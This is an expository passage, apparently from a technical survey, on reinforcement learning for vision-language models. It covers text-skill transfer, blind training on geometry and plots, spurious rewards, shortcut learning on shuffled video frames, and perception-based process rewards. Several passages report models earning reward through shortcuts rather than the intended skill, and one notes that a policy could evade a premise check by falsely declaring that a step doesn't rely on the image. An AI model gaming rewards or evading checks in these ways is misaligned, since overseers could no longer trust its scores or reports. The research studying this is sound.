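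Acuna and colleagues repeated the SFT and DPO stages on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which also accepts audio. Although the training data contained no audio, the model's score on questions about music rose from 67.33 to 70.20 after SFT and 70.35 after DPO. Scores on other sounds rose by about a point, and speech scores barely changed. On MMLU-Pro, the score rose from 47.00 to 49.82 after SFT and 51.07 after DPO. DPO therefore added to the text gain in this model, although the same kind of preference training had erased it in another. The team did not report a GRPO version of the omni model.

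### The Kimi K2.5 result

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), from Moonshot AI, makes the most direct claim that image rewards help text. The model it describes was pretrained on text and images together. Moonshot used only text in SFT, because adding human-designed examples of visual problem-solving made the model generalize less well. It then applied reinforcement learning to text and image tasks jointly.

According to the report, reinforcement learning on visual tasks raised the model's text scores by 1.7 points on MMLU-Pro and 2.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The developers say that text training gives the model its first visual skills and visual training then refines its text skills.

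GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so 2.1 points is about four questions. The MMLU-Pro gain is less likely to be chance because that test is far larger. But comparing scores before and after visual training can't show that the images caused the gains, since the same amount of further reinforcement learning on text might have done as well or better. The result is still evidence against the view that rewards on images must damage text skills, at least in a strong model trained on both text and images from early on.

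### Tasks that interfere in one batch

The obvious way to protect text skills is to keep text problems in the training data. A mixed batch might contain text math problems scored 1 or 0, bounding boxes scored by their overlap with a reference box, and open-ended replies scored by a reward model on its own scale.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which removes most differences in scale. Suppose two answers to a text problem score 1 and 0, and two bounding boxes for an image problem score 0.9 and 0.8. The advantages are +1 and −1 in both pairs. Vision-SR1 uses a version that only subtracts the mean, which would give ±0.5 for the text answers and ±0.05 for the boxes. The text problem would then have ten times the weight in training, an unintended effect of the wider spread in its scores.

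Differences in difficulty are harder to remove. Suppose half the prompts in a batch are text problems that the model solves 50% of the time, and half are chart questions that it solves 95% of the time. With eight rollouts per prompt, about 99% of the text groups contain both right and wrong answers, but only about 34% of the chart groups do. Groups without both provide no signal. Text therefore makes up half of the batch but about three-quarters of the useful groups, and this share changes as the model improves on text.

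Response length can also affect the balance between text and image tasks. If a mathematics solution has 1,900 tokens and a bounding-box response has 100, averaging over all tokens gives mathematics 95% of the weight. Averaging within each response first gives them equal weight. Rewards from the two tasks may also have opposite effects on the model's general tendency to write long responses, since longer reasoning often helps in mathematics but may not help the model locate a cup.

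Xiaomi's developers ran into these problems when they trained MiMo-VL-7B on reasoning, perception, grounding and human preferences in a single run, using text, images and video. The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports that mixed training improved the model overall but that tasks interfered with one another. The tasks differed in difficulty and in how quickly responses grew longer, which made it hard to improve every skill at once. This kind of interference can occur without a faulty verifier, unlike the collapse of the GLM run.

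Acuna and colleagues list MiMo-VL's scores on five image tests before and after reinforcement learning. Three scores rose and two fell, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.1. None of the five is a text test, so the scores don't show how much the text problems in the training mix protected the model's text skills.

### Grouping prompts by the inputs they need

In *MAPLE*, Verma, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose sorting prompts before training by the inputs they require. They built multiple-choice questions about videos and labeled each with the smallest set of inputs sufficient to answer it. The possible inputs are the picture track, the audio and the subtitles, which give seven combinations. Their baseline mixes the questions freely and always gives the model all three inputs. In their method, all questions in a batch have the same label, and the model receives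 only the inputs in that label.

Sorting should make training steadier because it reduces the variance of the updates. In a mixed batch, this variance comes from variation within each combination and from differences between combinations, and sorting removes the second part. The argument is weaker for GRPO because all the rollouts in a group share one prompt and need the same inputs, so rewards from different combinations are never averaged together.

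The experiments used Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Sorting reduced the variance of the updates by 12.89%, but accuracy on 5,001 test questions rose only from 58.58% to 58.68%, about five questions. Verma and colleagues then added weights that favor combinations the model does badly on and put those combinations earlier in each pass, and accuracy reached 59.82%. On a second task, captioning graded by a language model, sorting alone raised the average score from 67.67 to 73.88. Most of that gain came from captions based on audio or subtitles, perhaps because the baseline was always trained with the pictures.

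The reported 3.18-times speedup is in the time per training step, which fell from 523 seconds to 165 with the full recipe. Much of the reduction comes from discarding prompts whose rollouts all earn the same reward, and some presumably comes from feeding the model fewer inputs, neither of which has much to do with interference.

MAPLE doesn't test whether text skills survive image training. Its closest equivalent to a text task is the set of 76 questions that need only subtitles. The baseline scored 63.82% on these and the best version 61.35%, a difference of about two answers. The same sorting could be applied to text and image prompts, but the small gain on questions gives little reason to expect much benefit.

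### Why the results conflict

Differences in measurement may explain part of the conflict. Li, Yu and colleagues report an MMLU-Pro score of 33.4 for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, while Acuna and colleagues report 47.15 for the same model. This gap of almost 14 points is larger than most of the effects in dispute. None of these studies reports how many responses on text tests had no usable answer before and after training, which would show how much of a gain comes from formatting.

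The results don't follow model size in any simple way. In Vision-SR1, the 3-billion-parameter model gained on every text test and the 7-billion-parameter model lost ground on MATH-500, yet Kimi K2.5, with roughly a trillion parameters, gained. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the solutions used for SFT in Vision-SR1, so the smaller model was trained on the work of a model better at math, while the larger one was trained on its own output. If the scores labeled "before RL" also predate SFT, as the low baselines suggest, the source of the solutions, rather than size itself, could explain why the two models' results differed.

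The share of text in training fits the pattern better. Vision-SR1's reinforcement learning and the GRPO stage in *Long Grounded Thoughts* used only image questions, and both models lost some text ability. Kimi K2.5 trained on both text and images, but it also differs in size, pretraining and data, and none of these experiments varies only the share of text. Including text is a sensible precaution, but the right amount is unknown.

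There is even less evidence on how training length affects text skills. When Acuna and colleagues extended GRPO from 70,000 examples to 129,000, average accuracy on image tests fell from 75.7% to 74.6%, so more training can hurt. They did not publish text scores from during training, which would have shown whether forgetting starts early or builds up gradually.

The evidence is strongest for the starting model's influence on how image training affects text skills. The two Qwen models in *Long Grounded Thoughts* began within 0.2 points of each other on MMLU-Pro and improved by similar amounts with SFT, but were four points apart after DPO. The preference pairs favor the shorter of two correct responses, which might have discouraged long reasoning on text, but that can't be the whole explanation if the omni model benefited from DPO. Some of the gap could also be chance, since the paper reports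 only one run per model.

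## When the right answer can be earned without the image

A VLM trained on questions about images may learn nothing from the images. A verifier checks only the final answer, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model guessed it, worked it out from the question's wording, or read it from the image. To measure how much the images contribute, researchers use blind training, in which they train the model on the same questions with every image removed or replaced by a blank one, then test it with real images.

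### Geometry without the figures

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B in four ways on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with figures. Each question came with its real figure, a caption instead of the figure, no image, or a uniform gray canvas. An untrained copy of the model wrote the captions without knowing the questions. Everything else stayed the same, including the 1,288 problems, the 100 steps of GRPO, the frozen vision encoder and the reward for a correct answer.

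On 601 new problems, the untrained model solved 17.5% with the real figure, 9.0% with a gray canvas and 6.8% with no image. The table gives the gains over those scores in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Training input | Real figure at test | Share of full gain | Gray canvas at test | No image at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real figure | +23.8 | 100% | +1.9 | +3.6 |
| Caption | +17.1 | 72% | +2.4 | +3.7 |
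| No image | +13.7 | 57% | +1.5 | +4.4 |
| Gray canvas | +12.5 | 52% | +1.4 | +3.2 |

More than half of the apparent learning from figures was available without them. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training on gray canvases recovered 78% of the gain, with a 95% interval of 64% to 92%. That estimate comes from one run with figures and one without.

Better formatting explains only part of this. For 497 of the 601 problems, the verifier could already extract an answer from the smaller model's response before training. On those problems, the gain was 20.0 points with real figures and 10.1 with gray canvases, so the gain without the image was still about half as large.

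Blind training works because the model gets some answers right without the figure. If it had a 7% chance of solving each problem, about 30% of groups of five rollouts would contain at least one correct answer, and GRPO would reinforce whatever led to it. That might be a sensible choice of theorem or just the habit of finishing the calculation and stating an exact result, and the experiment doesn't identify which.

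### Needing the image without learning from it

A model trained without images can get better at image problems, yet lose nearly all of that gain when the test images are removed. This follows from the simple accuracy model given earlier, in which accuracy on image problems is roughly v, the chance of reading the image correctly, times s, the chance of then solving the problem. Blind training can raise s, but without images at test time v is close to zero, so accuracy is low both before and after training.

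Removing the images from a test therefore shows whether a model uses them, but blind training is needed to show whether it learned from them. The model trained with real figures gained 23.8 points when tested with images and 3.6 without. A researcher who ran only this check might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to read figures.

The rest of the gain isn't necessarily visual either. With real figures, more rollouts are correct, so more groups provide a signal, and that extra signal could improve the model's reasoning as well as its ability to read figures.

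### Random rewards on text

Experiments on text had already shown that training can raise scores without something that seemed essential, a reward tied to correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text model specialized in mathematics, with several rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

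| Reward | Which rollouts earn 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that match the reference | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Incorrect label | Those that match a wrong answer the model tends to give | +24.1 |
| Random | Half of all rollouts, by chance | +21.4 |
| Format | Those with an answer in a box | +13.8 |

Before training, the model already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with even the random reward eventually raised the share of answers with code above 90%.

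Random rewards favor no behavior on average, so Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's clipping of each token's probability ratio. If the ratio is clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2, a token with probability 0.1 reaches its cap at 0.12, but a token with probability 0.9 can never reach its cap of 1.08 because no probability exceeds 1. Updates can therefore keep strengthening what the model already tends to write, even when the rewards are noise. Without clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance from run to run.

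This explanation is still in dispute. Gupta and Joshi describe two rival explanations. One is that the model had already seen the test. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, and only correct rewards brought stable gains on a clean benchmark. The other is that strong models generally improve this way, since the clipping effect seems too small to provide a signal and some models outside the Qwen family also gained. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how concentrated the model's predictions are. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the base model's starting score is probably too low because the prompt format didn't suit it, which would inflate every gain.

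Blind training and random rewards both suggest that reinforcement learning partly brings out abilities the model already has. Shao and colleagues left the questions intact but assigned rewards at random, whereas Ye and colleagues removed the images and still rewarded correct answers. The gain from blind training therefore doesn't need a special explanation such as clipping. Memorized wording can't explain much of that gain, because accuracy stayed low when the test images were missing, though a familiar figure could still prompt a remembered answer.

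In text-only training, a closer parallel is to remove the question. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards and prompts made of random tokens, either alone or with a written instruction to solve a math problem. The two kinds of prompt led to sharply different results, so the instruction affected what the model learned even without a question to answer. A geometry question with a gray canvas contains much more information than random tokens and an instruction.

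Both findings also depend heavily on Qwen models. Shao and colleagues found that rewards unrelated to correctness usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models, so the blind share could be quite different in another family of VLMs.

### Which visual skills improve

Ye and colleagues tested models on plots of labeled points to find out what ordinary training improves. In the easiest task, a mark shows the model which value to read. In a harder one, the question names a point, and the model must find it before reading its value. In the hardest, which they call discovery, the question gives only a relation, such as "the point with the smallest y-coordinate", and the model must work out which point fits.

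The tests on marked and named points used pairs of plots that differ in one fact, so the same question has a different answer for each plot. A pair counts only if the model answers correctly for both plots. A model that ignores the image and always gives its most likely answer would give the same answer for both and score zero. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter models from the geometry experiment.

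| Training input | Marked points | Named points |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained score) | 32.0 | 45.5 |
| Real figure | +14.3 | +1.8 |
| No image | +10.8 | −1.3 |
| Gray canvas | +13.8 | −2.8 |

Training on gray canvases improved the reading of a marked value about as much as training on real figures did, and finding a named point barely improved. The larger model learned slightly more from the figures. Its score for finding a named point rose by 3.5 points with real figures and 1.2 with gray canvases, though the 1.2-point change could be chance. On plots of 20 points, its discovery score fell from 47.0% to 46.0% with either kind of training.

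### How long training eroded grounding

Ye and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model for 400 steps, with real figures throughout. These runs used a trainable vision encoder, unfiltered problems and an added format reward. The table gives both runs' scores in percent.

| Step | Run 1, geometry | Run 1, named points | Run 2, geometry | Run 2, named points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 45.5 | 17.5 | 45.5 |
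| 100 | 43.1 | 47.7 | 42.8 | 46.5 |
| 200 | 48.3 | 45.0 | 49.6 | 44.7 |
| 300 | 46.4 | 44.0 | 44.9 | 40.0 |
| 400 | 43.6 | 40.7 | 45.3 | 41.3 |

By the end, the geometry score had risen by more than 26 points in both runs, but the model had become worse than the untrained one at finding a named point. Comparing only the first and last geometry scores would have missed this decline. However, the geometry score peaked at step 200, when grounding was within a point of its starting value, so keeping the checkpoint with the best geometry score would have avoided most of the decline in grounding.

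The cause is uncertain because the recipe differs from the 100-step experiment in several ways at once. The trainable encoder is one suspect.

Each of the three models trained on gray canvases failed between 45 and 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and 39 of those pairs were the same in all three. Their wrong answers were also nearly always identical, most commonly 1 where the correct answer was −1. Models trained on real figures often made the same mistakes, so the training images can't be the cause. The models may drop minus signs because geometry answers are mostly lengths and angles, which are positive, so the reward does little to preserve the sign.

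### Visual necessity and learnability

Ye and colleagues propose keeping the reward and changing the training questions. They consider a question good if it has both visual necessity and learnability. Visual necessity means that a correct answer depends on the image. Learnability means that the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so that GRPO has answers with different rewards to compare.

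They measured the image's contribution and learnability by sampling 16 responses to each question with the image and 16 without. If the model is right in 8 of 16 responses with the image and 6 of 16 without, the image adds 12.5 percentage points to accuracy. If it is right in 8 with the image and none without, the image adds 50 points. A question is learnable only if the 16 responses with the image include at least one right and one wrong answer.

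Suppose each rollout is correct with probability p. The chance that a group of five contains both right and wrong answers is

1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

At p = 0.5, the chance that a group of five contains both right and wrong answers is 1 − 0.031 − 0.031 ≈ 0.94. At p = 0.95, all five are right with probability 0.774, so the chance of a mixed group falls to about 0.23, and correctness provides a signal only about a quarter as often. The chance is the same at p = 0.05, where all five are wrong with probability 0.774.

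Many developers filter questions by difficulty, but this addresses only learnability. A question that the model can answer half the time from its wording alone passes the filter easily, even though it teaches the model nothing about the image.

On existing multiple-choice tests, correct guesses can hide how much the image matters. Without images, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model keeps 83% of its accuracy on BLINK and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, so the two tests seem to depend on images to a similar degree. On BLINK, the model scores 49.3% with images and 40.9% without, while guessing alone would score 37.7%. Removing the images therefore cuts its lead over guessing from 11.6 points to 3.2, which leaves about 27% of that lead. On MathVerse, the model keeps 66% of its lead.

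### The lowest point on the plot

Ye and colleagues built their training questions from computer-drawn plots. In one example, the plot shows eight labeled points, and the model must give the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. That point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. The paired plot is identical except that K8 is at (6, −1). K8 is still the lowest point, but the answer is now 6.

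A model without the plot has no basis for choosing between −1 and 6. The question doesn't mention K8, so the model has to find the right point before reading its position. Other pairs change which point is lowest, or change the plot in a way that doesn't affect the answer. To do well on all of them, the model has to respond to the changes that affect the answer and ignore the others.

The training set had 2,880 prompts on plots of 8 or 12 points. Half asked for a coordinate and half for the label of the point that fits the relation. Without the images, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model gave correct answers in 133 of 46,080 responses, or 0.3%. For 92.9% of the prompts, the image helped and the model gave both correct and incorrect answers.

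The team then trained this model with ordinary GRPO, treating the twins as separate prompts and keeping the encoder frozen. Half the reward was for correctness and half for format. On plots with 20 points, more crowded than any in training, accuracy at discovery rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. Three more runs with different seeds reached 73.0% to 76.0% after 30 steps. When a gray canvas replaced the test image, accuracy was zero.

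The average training reward passed 0.97 by step 13, but accuracy on crowded plots kept rising until about step 75, so a flat reward curve is a poor signal to stop training.

In another version, the training questions named the point whose coordinate the model had to read, and separate questions still asked which point fitted a relation. These models scored 69.5% to 72.0% on discovery, although they were not trained on it. By contrast, Li and colleagues' model combined its shape and grid skills poorly on images. In this experiment, both skills used the same kind of picture, which may have made them easier to combine.

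### A caption that gives away the answer

Ye and colleagues repeated the training with gray canvases and, separately, with the real plots plus captions written by a much larger VLM that hadn't seen the questions. Given only the captions, the untrained model could answer roughly half of the coordinate questions at the training densities. The table compares the versions after 30 steps, using the same three seeds for each. The final column gives the gain in discovery on 20-point plots, tested with the real image alone.

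| Training input | Correct answers in training, step 30 | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | 97–99% | +32.3 |
| Real image and caption | 97–99% | +12.0 |
| Gray canvas | 2–5% | −3.0 |

The gray-canvas result shows that practice with the wording and the answer format doesn't produce the gain. It is weaker evidence about the role of the image, because the blind model earned almost no reward for correctness and so had little to learn from. In the geometry experiment, blind rollouts were correct more often.

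The caption result is more informative because the model saw the same images with captions as without and earned the same reward by step 30, but learned much less about finding points. Every run with captions ended below every run without them. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model learned to read the caption. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that their models came to rely on facts repeated in the prompt. It also suggests that the faster learning with captions in Gym-V may not mean that the models read the images better.

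Learning to read captions may not account for the whole difference. The captions raised starting accuracy from about 32% to 54%, so the reward may have reached its ceiling sooner and left fewer groups that provided a training signal.

### Beyond coordinate plots

After 100 steps, the model's score on the separate test of named points, which the team had built before the training set, rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. Its scores for reading values in other visual formats changed by at most 5.3 points. The skill transferred to new coordinate plots, but there is little sign that it transferred to other formats.

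Training only on these plots also hurt performance on ordinary questions. The team mixed them with ViRL39K, a general collection of image questions, and trained for 30 steps. Scores are percentages, and a dash means the comparison has no score.

| Share of constructed plots | Discovery gain, 20 points | ViRL39K | MathVista | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 50.9 | 68.2 | 53.6 |
| None | −1.0 | 54.8 | – | – |
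| One-third | +27.5 | 51.9 | 69.6 | 54.7 |
| All | +33.0 | 41.9 | 53.2 | 45.7 |

A one-third share gave more than 80% of the full gain in discovery without lowering the other scores, but it lost most of ordinary training's improvement on ViRL39K. Each mixture had only one run.

The evidence for this remedy is strong on synthetic plots, but the remedy is untested elsewhere. Ye and colleagues trained only Qwen2.5-VL models, and their paper is a preprint from October 2026 that no other group has had time to replicate. In a synthetic plot, a program can move one point and compute exactly how the answer changes. For photographs, developers would first have to measure how much each question depends on the image, and a useful twin would be much harder to make.

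### Which parts of the model change

The vision encoder was frozen in the plot experiments, so the improvement must have come from how the language model used the same visual tokens. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) reach a similar view by taking trained models apart and combining their layers, an approach they call Frankenstein-style.

They compared three published recipes before and after reinforcement learning on three measures. The vision score counts a question only if the model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly with a black one. The alignment score counts a math problem only if the model solves it both with the figure and with a black image plus a written description. The reasoning score uses text problems. Each cell shows the score after SFT on the left and the score after reinforcement learning on the right.

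| Recipe | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 47 → 42 | 55 → 61 | 78 → 78 |
| MMR1 | 44 → 50 | 46 → 54 | 60 → 62 |
| Revisual | 40 → 35 | 56 → 59 | 81 → 88 |

Only alignment improved in all three, while average scores on standard benchmarks rose at every stage. The falls in the vision score don't prove that the models saw less, because the score can also fall when training makes a model better at guessing without the image. The model then gets more questions right when shown a black image, and those questions stop counting toward the score.

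To locate the changes, Li, Li and Zhou built hybrids that combined the early layers of the model after SFT with the middle and late layers of the model after reinforcement learning. Compared with the SFT models, these hybrids gained 3 to 5 points in alignment and 1 to 4 in reasoning. Their vision scores fell in two recipes and rose in one. In the fully trained models, the reasoning tokens also gave more weight to the visual tokens in the middle and late layers.

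They then froze one third of the layers at a time during reinforcement learning. Normal training raised alignment from 21 to 29 and reasoning from 26 to 34. With the late layers frozen, the scores still reached 27 and 34, which doesn't support their conclusion that the late layers are necessary for the gains. There is better evidence that changes in the middle and late layers can produce the gains than that these changes are necessary.

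### Watching a video out of order

The geometry experiments compare a few checkpoints, so they don't show when a model starts to rely on shortcuts. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tracked this more closely in Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on questions about videos. Xu shuffled the frames and counted how often the model's answer stayed the same. The share of unchanged answers was about 75% to 78% before step 16, rose sharply between steps 16 and 24, and then leveled off at about 91%. A second seed gave nearly the same curve.

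Xu also tried a reward with a penalty for correct answers that survive the shuffling:

r = 0.9a + 0.1f − λh

Here a is 1 for a correct answer, f is 1 for the right format, and h is 1 if the answer is correct and doesn't change when the frames are out of order. λ is the strength of the penalty. For responses in the right format, the rewards are as follows.

| Answer to the normal video | Answer after shuffling | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
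|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Different | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | Same | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Same or different | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

As λ went from 0 to 1 to 2, the share of unchanged answers fell from 91% to 67% to 48%, and accuracy fell from 82% to 61% to 55%. Xu suggests that the shortcut had inflated accuracy and the penalty removed the excess. But with either penalty, a wrong answer earns more than a correct one that stays the same after shuffling. Some questions, such as the color of a car, have the same answer in any order, so even a model that used the input properly would lose reward for answering them correctly. The penalty may therefore have trained the model to answer incorrectly.

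Timing also seemed to matter. Xu added the penalty with λ = 1 for 50 steps, starting from different checkpoints. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% when the penalty began before the sharp rise, but stayed between 78% and 88% when it began long after. Xu infers that a shortcut is harder to remove once it has formed. But in the longer training run, which had the same penalty from the start, the share first climbed to 89% and only later fell to 67%. A formed shortcut can evidently fade under this penalty, so 50 steps may have been too few.

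## Rewarding perception and intermediate steps

Ye and colleagues changed the training questions but kept the ordinary correctness reward. Other researchers instead add rewards for when a VLM reads the image correctly or makes progress toward the answer.

### From text steps to visual premises

The idea of rewarding intermediate steps comes from text, where a process reward model scores each step of a solution. Suppose a written problem gives a shop's sales as 40 in January and 70 in March. A process reward model can check the step "70 − 40 = 30" because the question and the earlier steps contain everything that step relies on. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists human judgments and estimates from sampling among the usual sources of training labels. For the sampling estimates, a program continues the solution many times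 from a given step and counts how often it reaches the correct answer. Developers use the step scores to choose among several finished answers (best-of-N selection) or as a reward in training.

If the sales figures are in a bar chart, a text-only scorer can't detect when valid arithmetic uses a value misread from the chart. A scorer that sees the chart may misread it too.

*VisualPRM* (2025) introduced a process reward model for images, a large training set, and VisualProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions with step labels. *ViLBench* (2025) is another benchmark for process rewards on image tasks. In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) give an example in which VisualPRM rewarded a fluent step about a cylindrical hole that didn't exist in the figure. A low score is also ambiguous, since it may reflect bad reasoning or a visual fact that the scorer misread. Later designs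 therefore try to check the reading of the image separately from the reasoning.

### A checklist of visual facts

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) introduce a method called PEARL in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*. They found that ordinary GRPO greatly reduced a VLM's reasoning errors on WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, but barely changed its perception errors.

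For each training question, GPT-4.1 writes a checklist of short questions about the visual facts needed to answer it. For the shop's chart, these might ask for the height of each bar. The policy answers the whole checklist five times, without reasoning, and a verifier marks every answer. Let P be the average share of correct answers. If P is zero, PEARL skips the original question. Otherwise, the policy also writes five reasoned answers to it, and PEARL changes their advantages to

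advantage × min(P, 0.5)

A separate GRPO term, with a weight of 0.1, trains the model on the checklist answers themselves.

The skipping rule, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a gate, rarely applies. With four checklist questions and five attempts, one correct answer out of 20 gives P = 0.05, which is enough to continue. The multiplier then shrinks the update to a twentieth of its usual size.

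P is also the same for every reasoned answer to a question. In the earlier chart example, PEARL would give the same negative advantage to rollout B, which misread a bar, and rollout C, which did the wrong calculation. The multiplier changes how much the model learns from the question as a whole, so any correction of the misreading has to come from training on the checklist.

An ablation on Qwen2.5-VL-7B adds the parts one at a time. The scores are averages over six tests of mathematics and logic with images.

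| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.2 |
| Adding the checklist questions, graded normally | 45.8 |
| Changing the filter and removing the drift penalty | 46.7 |
| Adding the skipping rule and the multiplier | 47.9 |

Only the last step isolates the link between perception and reasoning, and it accounts for 1.2 of the 3.7 points. Another 1.6 came from practicing on extra questions. Raising the weight of this practice from 0.1 to 1 lowered the average to 45.2. A denser checklist with more questions, based on a full description of each image, didn't help either, scoring 45.5.

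PEARL also raised the average score of a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 62.0 to 63.5, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it to 61.1. Even with PEARL, two of the six scores were below the untrained model's.

The method requires extra rollouts in training and a strong model to write the checklists. Zhang and colleagues still report that training took less time than with DAPO, partly because PEARL skips some questions. A wrong response to a checklist question also doesn't always mean that the model misread the image, because the instructions to GPT-4.1 allow questions that need a calculation or work backward from the answer.

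### Training only the vision encoder

In PEARL, the checklist reward can change the whole model. Cho, Park and Park (2026) argue in *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* that it should train only the vision encoder. Their method, Module-Specific Policy Optimization, trains the vision encoder on the checklist reward and the projector and language model on the answer reward.

They also wrote stricter checklists, which exclude questions that the model could answer from the text or only by calculation. Their method averaged 37.2 on seven tests with the stricter checklists and 36.0 with PEARL's instructions.

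The reward for one attempt at a checklist is

reward = sign × |2p − 1|

The sign is positive if the model answers more than 70% of the questions correctly and negative otherwise. The value p is the probability that the model's underlying accuracy exceeds 70%, given the attempt and a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy as equally likely beforehand. A four-question checklist gives the following rewards.

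| Correct answers | Share correct | p | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 0.83 | +0.66 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.47 | +0.06 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.16 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.03 | −0.94 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.00 | −1.00 |

Three correct answers just pass the threshold, but four questions are too few to show that the model is reliable, so the reward is close to zero.

The method compares 12 attempts at the same checklist, as in GRPO, and sets an advantage to zero if it conflicts with the sign. It then multiplies the result by

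0.9 × √(u(1 − u))

where u is the share of correct final answers to the original question. This factor is largest when half the answers are correct and zero when all of them are wrong. If the model misreads a chart so consistently that it never reaches the answer, the encoder gets no update, even though the checklist could have exposed the misreading. PEARL can still learn from such a question, provided that some checklist answers are correct and others aren't.

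Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K and varied which reward reached which part.

| Reward for vision encoder | Reward for projector and language model | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Answer | 35.20 |
| None (frozen) | Answer | 35.87 |
| Checklist and answer | Answer | 36.13 |
| Checklist and answer | Checklist and answer | 34.00 |
| Checklist | Answer | 37.21 |

The last two rows use the same checklists, so extra data can't explain the 3.2-point difference. Sending both rewards everywhere was worse than ordinary GRPO, which seems to contradict PEARL. But PEARL gives the checklist a low weight, while Cho and colleagues trained small added matrices inside each part of the model for only 16 steps. They didn't compare the two methods directly because PEARL's training code wasn't available.

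Their gain also depends on the settings. All 35 combinations they tried of the threshold and the checklist reward's weight beat ordinary GRPO, but the median was 36.06, only 0.2 points above simply freezing the encoder. They chose their final settings fairly, on separate validation problems, but a gain this sensitive could easily shrink on other data.

The direct evidence of better perception is also modest. On 943 new checklist questions, with 12 attempts at each, the trained model answered correctly 63% of the time. This was 1.5 percentage points more than a model trained with PAPO, another method designed to improve perception. Each step of checklist training took about 26 minutes longer than a step of GRPO.

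### Checking a premise before scoring a step

Wang, Guan and colleagues apply the separation to a step scorer. Their method prompts the policy to state the visual fact behind each step, or to declare that the step doesn't rely on one. An extractor model independently lists facts from the image, once per question. A matching program then gives each of the M stated facts a support score p between 0 and 1, and the reliability of the whole answer is

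r = exp((1/M) × Σ log(ε + p))

This is a geometric mean, with a small constant ε to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The scorer's reward for a step that relies on the image becomes

reward = base reward × σ(β(r − τ))

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, τ is the reliability at which it reaches one-half and β controls how steep it is. Rewards for other steps stay the same.

Suppose the extractor correctly reads the shop's bars as 40 and 70. Rollout B claims 40 and 60, and these premises get support scores of, say, 1 and 0.04. Their geometric mean is 0.2, while their arithmetic mean would be 0.52. The lower score is more appropriate because one bad premise is enough to make the answer unreliable. Rollout D scores lower still because it misreads both bars, even though the errors cancel out and its final answer is correct.

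But the multiplier shrinks negative rewards as well as positive ones. If the scorer correctly gives a misreading −0.8, low reliability might change that to −0.1, which makes the answer look better. The multiplier also can't change a reward's sign, so if the cutoff between correct and incorrect steps is zero, it can't change any step's label.

The method labeled steps better on VisualProcessBench, so the improvement probably comes from the extracted facts, which the scorer also receives as evidence. The table shows how removing the facts, the image or both affects a 7-billion-parameter scorer. The measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect steps.

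| Input to the scorer | With extracted facts | Without extracted facts |
|---|---|---|
| With image | 67.5 | 62.1 |
| Without image | 54.9 | 48.2 |

VisualPRM scored 62.0, about the same as this scorer without the facts. The results also give some evidence on whether a text grader could work from a written description. The facts helped a scorer that had no image, but it still did worse than one with the image and no facts. This scorer normally has an image, so one trained for text from the start might use the facts better.

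The facts also helped other graders. Qwen3-VL-235B, prompted as a judge, improved from 58.5 to 65.5 when given the facts. The extractor adds little computation because it runs once for all the candidate answers to a question, but training it took about 26,000 examples written by a much larger VLM.

Wang, Guan and colleagues also used their scorer to select the best of eight answers from another family of VLMs, InternVL2.5. Across six tests, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 36.7 without selection, 45.1 with VisualPRM and 46.4 with their scorer. VisualPRM did better, 35.8 to 29.5, on the version of MathVerse that puts the whole problem in the image, so checking premises doesn't always help on problems that depend most on reading the image.

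These results come from using the check to choose among finished answers, not to train the policy. If trained with the check, the policy could learn to evade it by declaring that a step doesn't rely on the image. The researchers acknowledge that the policy can already underreport this reliance.

### Penalizing a misreading during training

Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, do use a step scorer in training. Their scorer, Perceval, is a VLM that compares each claim in an answer with the image and copies out the exact words that are wrong. It learned from examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro had annotated. For each token in a flagged passage, the advantage A becomes

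A − α × |A|

with α = 0.1. Other tokens keep the original advantage.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PaLMR*, make accurate perception a condition for earning any reward:

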